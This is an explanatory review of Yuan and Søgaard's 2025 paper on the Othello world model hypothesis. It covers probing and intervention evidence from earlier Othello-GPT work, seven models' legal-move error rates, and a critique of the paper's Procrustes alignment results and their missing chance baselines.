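# Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025): what held up and what did not

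## What had earlier studies claimed about language models and the Othello board?

Earlier studies had concluded that a language model can form an internal model of the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually the next word of a text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) saw weaknesses in the method behind that conclusion. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on lists of Othello moves and asked whether the models arrive at similar internal representations of the board.

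Some researchers hold that language models learn only surface statistics, meaning long lists of correlations between words. Others think the models also come to represent the process that produced the text. This is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a sentence. In Othello, that state is the position on the board, which anyone can write down exactly.

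### The game and its move lists

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 by 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, which leaves 60 empty squares and so allows at most 60 moves. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc. A disc outflanks opposing discs when they form an unbroken straight row between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all the outflanked discs. Players must move if they can, and otherwise forfeit the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, which occasionally happens before the board is full.

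A game transcript lists only the squares played, such as C4 and C3, without the disc colours or flips. The full board position can still be worked out from the list, because the starting position never varies, the rules determine whose turn it is, and all flips are compulsory.

However, no single entry contains that position. The entry "C4" shows only that a player placed a disc there. The disc's present colour depends on every later move that outflanked it, including moves from the far side of the board. Working out the colours therefore takes more computation than finding the empty squares, since a square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list.

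### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 playable squares as a word. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. It has 8 layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters. Given a partial game, it outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the move that actually came next. The researchers did not give it the rules or the board, so the input did not state even that C4 is next to C5.

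They used two datasets that later work has also used. CHAMPIONSHIP contains games between people, who presumably played to win. Yuan and Søgaard count 132,588 of these games. SYNTHETIC contains about 24 million games of random legal moves, 20 million of them for training. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on SYNTHETIC, 5.17% after training on CHAMPIONSHIP, and 93.29% before any training.

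Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the games by generating a new training set without one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised sequences cannot explain this low error rate, but the test does not show what the network relied on instead.

To find out, Li and colleagues examined the network's hidden states. At each layer, the transformer computes a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list, based on that move and the ones before it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from such a vector, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Training the probe doesn't change the network. They trained 64 probes per layer, one for each square, and tested them on positions held back from training.

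How much a probe's success proves depends on how powerful the probe is. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and picks the largest. If it succeeds, the information was already there in a directly readable form. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right. It can recover information in more tangled forms, but it may also do some of the work that the researcher then credits to the model. That is why the same probes on a network with random parameters make a useful baseline. Across the eight layers, Li and colleagues found these error rates:

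| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on CHAMPIONSHIP | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on SYNTHETIC | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The main result is from layer 7, where the nonlinear probes' error fell from 26.2% on the network with random parameters to 1.7% on the one trained on SYNTHETIC. Training the network lowered the linear probes' error by only a few percentage points. Yuan and Søgaard describe the linear probes as performing "close to random", which is true only if "random" means the network with random parameters. The linear probes did far better than always guessing "empty", which gives an error of about 47%, because even random parameters preserve some information about which moves were played.

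### Changing the board inside the network

A probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore added interventions, in which they changed hidden states and observed the effect on the predicted moves.

Suppose a white disc is on E6. The researchers adjusted the hidden state x in small steps until the probe's output showed a black disc on E6 and an otherwise unchanged board. Each step replaced x with x − α · ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α sets the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise use unedited information, and then had the network predict the next move.

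If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The score counts the illegal moves among those N predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases with boards that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for predictions without the edit. Over another 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can never reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results on unreachable boards are more convincing because no training game could have contained those boards.

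Li and colleagues concluded from these results that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board, that this representation affects the model's predictions, and that it is nonlinear "in an essential way". The claim of nonlinearity was overturned the following year.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the SYNTHETIC network that Li and colleagues had released and relabelled the squares. In place of black, white and empty they used mine, yours and empty, as seen by the player to move. The opening moves C4 and C3 show the difference on two of the centre squares:

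| Position | To move | E5, colour | E5, relative | D4, colour | D4, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | white | yours |
| After Black plays C4 | White | white | mine | black | yours |
| After White plays C3 | Black | white | yours | white | yours |

The disc on E5 stays white throughout, but its relative label changes every turn because the player to move changes. Black's move flips the disc on D4 and White's move flips it back, so it always belongs to the opponent of the player to move and its relative label stays the same.

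Suppose the network stores "mine" and "yours" as opposite directions in its hidden states. The same white disc on E5 will then push the hidden state one way on one turn and the opposite way on the next. A linear probe for "white" needs a single direction that works on every turn, and there is none. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which probably explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

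With the new mine/yours labels, linear probes reached an accuracy of 90.9% at the shallowest layer and 99.6% at the best one. On the same network, linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75% or below, and even the nonlinear ones peaked at 98.7%. Yuan and Søgaard report only that relative coding brought the error below 10%, which understates the result because it describes the weakest layer; at the best layer the error was 0.4%. Garg (2026) has since found, in *How High Is 0.6?*, that the linear black/white score falls below a baseline that tracks who placed each disc but computes no flips, while the mine/yours score is well above it.

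Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copies of the network and got nearly the same figures, about 75% with colours and up to 99.5% with relative coding. They explain that relative coding suits the task because one network predicts the moves of both sides, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. People picture the discs as black and white, and Nanda and colleagues treat the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for.

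Nanda and colleagues also simplified interventions. Instead of the repeated small corrections Li and colleagues had needed, they added one vector to the hidden state x at each layer, giving x + α · p, where p is the probe's direction for mine, yours or empty and α again sets the size. Switching a disc from one side to the other this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no intervention and 0.12 with the older method. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

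The representation of the board is therefore linear, and it had seemed essentially nonlinear only because of the labels. This strengthened the larger claim that the network represents the board, because a linear probe is much less able to compute the board by itself. However, Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and increasingly so towards the end. The network may use simpler shortcuts when the board is nearly full. Interventions still worked in that phase (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the board representation still affects the network's predictions there but doesn't fully explain them.

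### The hypothesis and the three objections

Yuan and Søgaard revisit this evidence. Their Othello World Model Hypothesis is that language models trained on lists of Othello moves "can induce a relevant world model, including the Othello board layout". They define a world model as "a representation or a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism".

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure. If a move turns board A into board B, a matching operation turns the representation of A into the representation of B. The mapping may drop detail, such as the order in which the discs were placed, as long as each move still has a matching operation on what remains.

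*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) starts from the same idea but sets a weaker requirement. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must recover the current state of the world from the network's internal state, but the network need not simulate the effects of moves. To exclude trivial cases, the paper adds that an equally simple function must not be able to recover the world model from the input (otherwise the network has not learned it) or from the output (otherwise the task has forced it). A world model is causal if it also helps to determine what the network does. There is good evidence that a simple function can recover the mine/yours representation and that the representation is causal.

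Yuan and Søgaard's wording leaves open how general the claim is and what "layout" means. A single convincing network would be enough to support "can", and testing seven models can add evidence that the result is general. "Layout" may mean the current position of the discs, or it may mean the geometry of the board, such as which squares are neighbours. The probes and interventions of 2022 and 2023 tested the position, but much of the case against probing concerns the geometry.

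Yuan and Søgaard first object that probes are prone to spurious correlations. They cite *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Søgaard co-wrote. It describes a classifier that appeared to detect demographic attributes in a network's representations but generalised poorly to new samples, because it had relied on correlations specific to its data. This is a fair concern about any probe score taken alone, but the Othello interventions already answer part of it. If the probes had found an accidental pattern that the network does not use, pushing hidden states along the probes' directions would not have produced the right legal moves for boards that cannot occur in play. Yuan and Søgaard's introduction reports the probe errors of both studies but omits the interventions.

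The worry is still somewhat justified where nobody has intervened. Hazineh and colleagues found that a single-layer network also holds linear information about the board, but changing that information did not steer its moves. Edits at the last two layers of their 8-layer network also had no effect, although probes were close to their most accurate there.

Yuan and Søgaard's other two objections, which are related, are that probes do not show how information is arranged globally in a model and that they therefore miss properties such as spatial relations. Sixty-four separate probes, one for each square, could all be correct even if the network's internal directions for the neighboring squares C4 and C5 were no more related than those for C4 and the distant H8. A model that had also captured the board's geometry might represent the step from C4 to D4 in the same way as the step from F6 to G6,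 a regularity that would support reasoning by analogy.

Li and colleagues had looked at this informally by plotting the weights of their probes in three dimensions and joining neighbouring squares. The plots for the trained networks resembled the board's grid, while the plot for the random network was a jumbled version of it. Yuan and Søgaard accept that the plots suggest a meaningful structure but object that probing cannot measure it. They are right about this, and it was a real gap in the research in 2025.

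They proposed to fill this gap by looking for a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's. They wrote that if they found none, the earlier evidence was perhaps a spurious effect of probing. That overstates what the comparison could show, because two networks may both track every disc but arrange the information differently. The results of the interventions on Othello-GPT would also hold whether or not such a map existed.

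## Did all seven models learn to make legal moves?

After training on the full SYNTHETIC dataset, all seven models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They made far more errors after training on less data. The error rate also rose when the models had to predict two moves at a time, by much more than the one-move results would suggest.

### The models and their training

The seven models are GPT-2 from OpenAI, BART and LLaMA-2 from Meta, T5 and Flan-T5 from Google, Mistral from Mistral AI, and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. The companies released them between 2019 and 2024 to work with ordinary text. LLaMA-2 and Mistral each have about 7 billion parameters, well over 200 times as many as Othello-GPT.

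All seven models are transformers, so "architecture" in this study refers only to a choice between two layouts. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only models, in which one network processes the sequence from left to right and predicts the next item. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 add an encoder, a second network that processes the full input before the decoder starts generating output. The encoder played a small role here because BART's encoder received only the first move of the game and its decoder handled the rest, and T5 had a similar arrangement.

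Yuan and Søgaard trained two versions of each model. The pretrained version started with the parameters it had already learned from text, and the other started without them. They trained each version on 2,000, 20,000 or all of the training games from CHAMPIONSHIP, and on 2,000, 20,000, 200,000, 2 million or all of those from SYNTHETIC. They held out the last 20,000 games of each dataset, half for validation and half for testing. Like Li and colleagues, they measured how often the model's most probable next move was illegal.

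Yuan and Søgaard presented the paper as a poster at "World Models: Understanding, Modelling and Scaling", a workshop at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop was non-archival and also accepted work in progress. However, the paper's pages carry the header "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2025", and The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* also describes it as published at the conference.

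### Errors on the next move

The table gives one-hop error, the percentage of single-move predictions that are illegal. The first figure in each cell is for the model without language pretraining, and the second is for the pretrained version.

| Model | CHAMPIONSHIP, all games | SYNTHETIC, 20,000 games | SYNTHETIC, 2 million games | SYNTHETIC, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.6 / 13.6 | 26.8 / 32.4 | 10.4 / 14.1 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
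| BART | 4.7 / 13.7 | 31.7 / 35.8 | 16.3 / 16.6 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| T5 | 4.3 / 3.8 | 28.7 / 36.9 | 10.1 / 13.9 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 23.7 / 25.4 | 7.7 / 8.7 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 5.7 / 7.0 | 35.4 / 41.5 | 10.2 / 7.6 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| Mistral | 4.2 / 3.3 | 34.4 / 30.6 | 8.3 / 7.7 | <0.1 / <0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.5 / 6.0 | 37.8 / 39.3 | 9.2 / 10.8 | <0.1 / <0.1 |

When trained on all the games, GPT-2 without pretraining has error rates close to the 5.17% and 0.01% of Othello-GPT, which has a similar design. This part of the earlier work therefore held up when other researchers repeated it.

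SYNTHETIC is harder to learn than CHAMPIONSHIP from the same number of games. With 20,000 training games, the versions without pretraining had error rates of 4.8% to 17.7% on CHAMPIONSHIP and 23.7% to 37.8% on SYNTHETIC. The test games came from the same dataset as the training games, and people probably repeat openings and habits that random play does not. Training on the full datasets gives a lower error on SYNTHETIC because it is roughly 200 times as large.

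The improvement with more data is also uneven. Going from 200,000 to 2 million SYNTHETIC games lowered the error of GPT-2 without pretraining only from 13.6% to 10.4%, and BART's rose from 14.2% to 16.3%. Going from 2 million to the full 24 million games cut every model's error by a factor of at least 70. The pretrained Flan-T5's error rose from 25.4% with 20,000 games to 45.0% with 200,000. The results tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

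Small error rates add up over a game. If errors were independent, a model with error rate e would make 60 legal moves in a row with probability (1 − e)^60, which is about 94% when e is 0.1% and about 5% when e is 5%. By this estimate, the models trained on all of SYNTHETIC could usually finish a game legally, and those trained on CHAMPIONSHIP almost never could.

Real errors are not independent, though. Garg found that the released Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that follow a forfeited turn. The move list doesn't mark forfeited turns. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the CHAMPIONSHIP version of Othello-GPT play games using its own top predictions, and every game was legal. When they replaced about one move in a hundred with a random legal move, only 66% of the games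 were legal, so the network's errors are concentrated in positions that its own play would not have reached.

### Layout, size and pretraining

Neither encoder-decoder nor decoder-only models did better overall. On the full CHAMPIONSHIP data, Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, had the lowest error without pretraining, and Mistral, a decoder-only model, had the lowest with pretraining. This is only weak evidence that architecture does not matter, because the task made little use of the encoders.

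Better evidence comes from networks that are not transformers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. The top prediction was legal 99.2% of the time for a simple recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one move to the next, and 99.6% for an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design. It was legal 99.9% of the time for a transformer and for Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also carry a running summary. Transformers are evidently not the only networks that can learn to make legal moves.

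Yuan and Søgaard conclude that larger models do better. Their best evidence comes from training small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 on 20,000 games without pretraining. Within each family, error fell as size increased, most clearly on SYNTHETIC. The comparison between families is less convincing. They single out Mistral and Flan-T5 as showing "clear superiority" over smaller models, but LLaMA-2 is as large as Mistral and, without pretraining, did no better than GPT-2 on the full CHAMPIONSHIP data and worse on 20,000 SYNTHETIC games.

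Flan-T5's lead over T5 is also hard to interpret. Flan-T5 is essentially T5 with further training on written instructions, and the version without pretraining lacks that training. Yet its error rate after 20,000 CHAMPIONSHIP games was 4.8%, compared with 15.2% for T5. The gap must come from size, smaller differences in design, training settings or chance. Yuan and Søgaard used the software's default settings throughout, which may suit some models better than others.

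Language pretraining usually raised the error rate. The pretrained version of a model had the higher error in 38 of 49 comparisons and the lower error in 10, with one tie. These comparisons leave out the full SYNTHETIC dataset, where every model's error is under 0.1%. Half of the 10 improvements were Mistral's, mostly on small datasets. With 2,000 SYNTHETIC games, for example, pretraining lowered Mistral's error from 48.2% to 33.8%. It also lowered LLaMA-2's error from 10.2% to 7.6% with 2 million SYNTHETIC games.

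Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may bias or distract a model learning the game. They also trained GPT-2, BART and Flan-T5 on datasets of 2,000 to 32,000 games, and the versions without pretraining improved faster at the start. This fits their suggestion, but default settings that happen to suit a fresh network better than a pretrained one could also explain it.

It is unclear what "non-pretrained" means for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, because Yuan and Søgaard trained these two models only through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Activation Boundary Matching* (2025) describes LoRA as freezing each d × k matrix of pretrained weights, W₀, and learning an update BA to add to it, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million unchanged.

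LoRA therefore normally depends on what the frozen weights already contain, and a model without pretraining has nothing useful there. Yuan and Søgaard may have frozen random weights and trained adapters on top. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) tests this set-up, though on small synthetic problems. If Yuan and Søgaard used it, it would be striking that adapters on 7 billion random weights brought the error below 0.1%, and that LLaMA-2 did better with random weights than with pretrained ones in five of its seven comparisons. They may instead have trained the non-pretrained versions in full, in which case those versions differ from the pretrained ones in training method as well as in pretraining. The paper does not specify which method they used, so the results for these two models are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

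### Two moves at a time

Yuan and Søgaard also had each model predict the next two moves, to test longer-term planning. When trained on all the data, the models had two-hop error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% on SYNTHETIC and 21.9% to 37.2% on CHAMPIONSHIP.

The SYNTHETIC figures are puzzling. If a model makes an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it should make at least one illegal move in two less than about 0.2% of the time. The lowest reported figure is 14 times that. CHAMPIONSHIP shows a similar gap. For GPT-2 without pretraining, an error rate of 5.6% per move would give about 11% over two moves if errors were independent, but the reported figure is 28.1%. The model's first move may lead to an unfamiliar position where a second error is more likely, which could explain some of the gap. But when Vafa and colleagues had Othello-GPT play games from its own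 predictions, it made long runs of consecutive moves that were all legal, whichever training set was used.

The explanation may lie in whether the model receives the first move before predicting the second. A language model ordinarily adds its first prediction to the sequence and then predicts again, so a two-hop test is two one-hop tests in a row. Predicting the second move without the first would be much harder, because the first move flips discs and so changes which moves are legal.

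The paper's formula leaves unclear which of these the models did. It gives the probability of the new moves in two forms that are meant to be equal. The first is a product of terms p(xᵢ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), in which every new move depends only on the moves already played. The second is a product of terms computed from x₁, …, xᵢ₊ₘ₋₁, which include the earlier new moves. Only the second matches the usual procedure, but errors of several percent are easy to understand only if the models used the first.

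Yuan and Søgaard attribute the higher error to strategy, arguing that a one-move test misses the deeper decisions that playing well requires. But the score counts every legal move as correct, however weak, so a model doesn't have to find strong moves to score well. Strategy is also irrelevant to SYNTHETIC, whose games are random. Until someone clarifies the procedure, the two-hop results are not good evidence about planning or about a limit on what the models have learned of the board.

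### What legal moves can show about the board

Knowing which squares are empty is not enough to make legal moves in Othello, because a legal move must also outflank at least one disc. A model with an error below 0.1% on games outside its training data has therefore found some way to extract most of the information it needs to choose a legal move.

How much a high rate of legal moves proves about a world model depends on the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Random moves are legal much less often in Othello, but the example shows that a high score should be compared with a baseline suited to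 the game.

They also prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if, in every position that can occur, it gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. Yuan and Søgaard's test is weaker because it checks only the most probable move, so a model can score perfectly by finding one legal move in each position, even if it is wrong about the other moves. The test also averages over typical games, which may leave out the positions where a model fails.

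A low error rate on ordinary games does not guarantee legal play everywhere, as experiments with chess show. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with the GPT-2 design and tested them against opponents that played legally but tried to provoke illegal moves. One model, trained by ordinary next-item prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability, in 67% when the opponent played at random, and in 97% when the opponent chose each move to make an illegal reply as probable as possible. Chess has more complicated rules than Othello, so these numbers don't carry over.

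Even a perfect score for legal moves in a given position would not show that a model had tracked the whole board. Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves. If no available move could outflank a disc or use it as an anchor, that disc may be black or white without changing which moves are legal. A model could fail to track that disc's colour and still score perfectly until a later move made the colour matter.

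## Do the models represent the board in the same way?

Yuan and Søgaard rotated one model's hidden states to align them with another's. The average cosine similarity after rotation was between 69% and 97%, where 100% means the same direction and 0% means perpendicular. The models therefore seem to have something in common, but the evidence that they share a representation of the board is much weaker, because the comparison has no baseline and does not involve the board.

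### Where the method comes from

The method was developed for translation. Software can represent each word as a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) trace the idea to Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who noticed in 2013 that the word vectors of different languages form similar patterns. Mikolov's group used 5,000 known translations to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to the other's. To translate another word, they applied the map to its vector and looked for the nearest word vector in the other language.

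In the Othello version, two models replace the two languages, and positions in a game replace words. Both models receive the same moves, so each hidden state in one corresponds to a hidden state in the other. The rows of a matrix X are n hidden states from one model, and the rows of Y are the corresponding states from the other. Each state is a list of d numbers. The supervised method finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖, the overall distance between the mapped states and their counterparts in Y.

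W must be orthogonal, so it can only rotate or reflect the whole set of points, preserving all lengths and angles. It therefore cannot compute the board by itself, the way a powerful probe might.

Finding W is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(W′X′Y),

where a prime marks a transposed matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes that trace as large as possible. A singular value decomposition splits X′Y into USV′, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ZS), with Z = V′W′U. Z is orthogonal too, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives W = UV′.

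If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2n minus twice the sum of the cosine similarities, so the same W also gives the highest average cosine similarity of any rotation on those pairs.

### Alignment without known pairs

Conneau and colleagues showed that the method can work without known translations. Their unsupervised version first trains W against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell mapped vectors of the first language from original vectors of the second, while W is adjusted to make the two harder to tell apart. This adversarial training roughly aligns the two sets of points.

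The method then refines the map. It picks out pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours after mapping, treats them as translations, and solves the Procrustes problem for them to get an improved map. It can repeat this step with the new map. From English to Spanish, Conneau and colleagues found the right translation for 81.7% of test words without using known translation pairs, and for 81.4% when they used them.

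The unsupervised version can also fail. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried it from English to Estonian and Finnish. It found the right translation for fewer than one in 1,000 words, though about one run in ten did far better with other random starting values. The method assumes that the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape, which is often false even for word vectors. If it correctly paired the hidden states of two Othello models, that would be substantial evidence that they share a structure.

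### A small example

Suppose that two models have hidden states of only two numbers, and consider two positions, P and Q:

| Position | Model A | Model B | Model A after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Before alignment, the two models' vectors for P are perpendicular to each other, as are their vectors for Q, so the average cosine similarity is 0. X is the identity matrix, so X′Y is Y. Since Y is orthogonal, W equals Y, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. After this turn, the two models' vectors coincide for both P and Q, and the average similarity is 1.

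However, the perfect score doesn't show whether the models represent P and Q alike, because any two perpendicular unit vectors in model B would also have given 1. The score is still 1 if A's P is matched with B's Q and A's Q with B's P, since a reflection makes both pairs coincide.

A third position, R, can test for a common structure because it was not used to choose W. If model A has R at (0.6, 0.8), the quarter turn moves it to (−0.8, 0.6). Finding model B's R there would be evidence of a common structure. If model B instead had R at (0.6, 0.8), the similarity for R would be 0.

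In larger spaces, a rotation can likewise perfectly align as many perpendicular vectors as there are dimensions. Real hidden states are not all perpendicular, and there may be many more of them than dimensions, so the score expected by chance has to be measured, for example by pairing the states at random and aligning them again. Another safeguard is to fit W on some games and test it on others.

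### The reported similarities

Yuan and Søgaard aligned the final-layer hidden states of models trained on 20,000 games. Their main table covers seven of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models. For these pairs, supervised alignment gave similarities of 69.2% to 93.1%, and unsupervised alignment gave 72.6% to 97.2%. The table leaves out Flan-T5, although it made the fewest illegal moves of the seven models when they were trained on 20,000 games without pretraining.

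The models in the table were still poor at the game, with one-hop errors of 14.8% to 17.7% on CHAMPIONSHIP and 26.8% to 37.8% on SYNTHETIC. The alignment results therefore do not describe the models that almost never made an illegal move. Models that make so many errors may share a partial representation of the board or something simpler.

Yuan and Søgaard did compare Flan-T5 with GPT-2 in a separate, layer-by-layer analysis. This is sensible because one network may compute the same information at an earlier layer than another, but it also creates many chances to find a high score. Two 12-layer networks, for example, have 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 scores can look good even if the networks have nothing in common.

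They also plotted the hidden states from one game using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The plot illustrates the similarity, but one game is not enough to test it. The main directions of variation may also reflect how far the game has progressed more than where the discs are.

### What agreement between models can add

Agreement between separately trained models provides evidence that one probe on one model cannot. A probe trained on board labels may pick up an accidental pattern in one network, but the same accident is less likely in a second network with different starting parameters and a different design. Alignment also needs no labels, so the researcher does not have to guess whether the network represents discs as black and white or as mine and yours. It also tests the overall arrangement of the hidden states, which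 64 separate probes do not, because one rotation has to fit all the states.

Søgaard had used this argument before in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote. The researchers aligned models trained on images with models trained on text. They argued that because the two kinds of model learn from independent data, any similarity between them must come from the world, "the only common source of bias".

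This argument is weaker for Othello because all the models learned from the same two collections of games. The models therefore have in common not only the rules but also every surface regularity in the move lists, such as which squares players tend to fill early. Conneau and colleagues found that English word vectors trained on the same texts aligned perfectly, even when produced by different methods, and that vectors trained on different texts aligned less well. A better test for Othello would align a model trained on CHAMPIONSHIP with one trained on SYNTHETIC, since human and random games share the rules but not the habits of human players.

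The earlier study also had stronger controls. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fitted each map on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. For each test image, they checked whether a correct name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates. The best pairs of models succeeded about 64% of the time. Random guessing, a baseline that used only word length and frequency, and an alignment with shuffled words all scored below 1%. Yuan and Søgaard report no comparable baseline from random vectors, shuffled pairs or untrained models.

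### The claim of 99% accuracy

"Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" claims in its abstract and introduction that the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding". Grounding means connecting a representation to what it stands for, which here would be a square or a position on the board. The reported results do not support this claim.

The highest score in the alignment table, 97.2%, is a cosine similarity, not an accuracy (the share of cases that a method gets right). In the example above, the wrong pairing of P and Q has a cosine similarity of 100% and an accuracy of 0%. Yuan and Søgaard report no test that matches hidden states to squares on the board, so they give no grounding accuracy. After training on all of SYNTHETIC, the models predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time, but that measures legal play, not grounding.

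### How high would the score be by chance?

Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether 69% or even 93% is high. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of many similarity measures, including Procrustes, rises as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of samples. Larger models usually have hidden states with more dimensions, so they can appear more alike for this reason alone.

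They correct for this by shuffling the pairs many times, computing the score each time, and finding the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. When the reported score is the highest over many pairs of layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest over those same pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a later study of similarities between networks, uses the same correction.

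The correction can change the conclusion, as Gröger and colleagues found when they re-examined a claim that image and text models become more alike as language models become more capable. The correlation between capability and similarity measured by Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39 after correction. Measures of whether two models agree on which items are close neighbours hardly changed.

Nobody has published the threshold for the seven Othello models. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) measured a similarity of about 0.68 for randomised vectors in a different Othello alignment. It aligned probe directions rather than hidden states, so its figure does not apply directly here. But if the threshold here were also 0.68, the lowest supervised score, 69.2%, would be only about 4% of the way from the threshold to a perfect score, and the highest, 93.1%, would be about 78% of the way.

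The chance level can also rise if a language model's hidden states all point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that GPT-2's hidden states for English text lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of almost 1. If two Othello models had such cones, rotating one cone onto the other would produce a high score for any pairing of positions. If the average similarity within each model were 0.9, for example, randomly paired states would score about 0.9 after alignment. Subtracting each model's average hidden state before alignment would remove most of this effect. It is unknown whether the Othello models have such narrow cones, but Yuan and Søgaard used the final layer, where the effect was strongest in GPT-2.

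### Agreement about something other than the board

Two models could score well above chance without representing the board in the same way. If both represent the move number, their hidden states will change in parallel as a game progresses, and this could raise the score. Shuffling all the pairs would not rule this out, because it also mixes early positions with late ones. Shuffling only among positions with the same move number would be a fairer baseline.

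The models' final hidden states may also be similar because their predictions are similar. Each model calculates its predictions from the hidden state its final layer produces, and all the models learned to predict the same kind of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes information that an equally simple function could recover from the output. The final-layer comparison does not separate this information from information that could count as a world model.

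These alternatives are inferences from the experiment's design, not findings about the seven models. A direct test would train a linear probe on one model to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, rotate another model's hidden states into the first model's space, and apply the same probe to them. If the probe classified the squares correctly in games not used to fit the rotation, the models would share a representation of the board and not just of the move number or the next move.

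### Problems with the printed method

The unsupervised method sometimes scored higher than the supervised one, which is odd because no rotation can have a higher average cosine similarity than the supervised solution on the same pairs of unit-length vectors. The two scores must therefore differ in some other way, such as the pairs used for scoring, the lengths of the vectors, or the use of a map that is not exactly a rotation.

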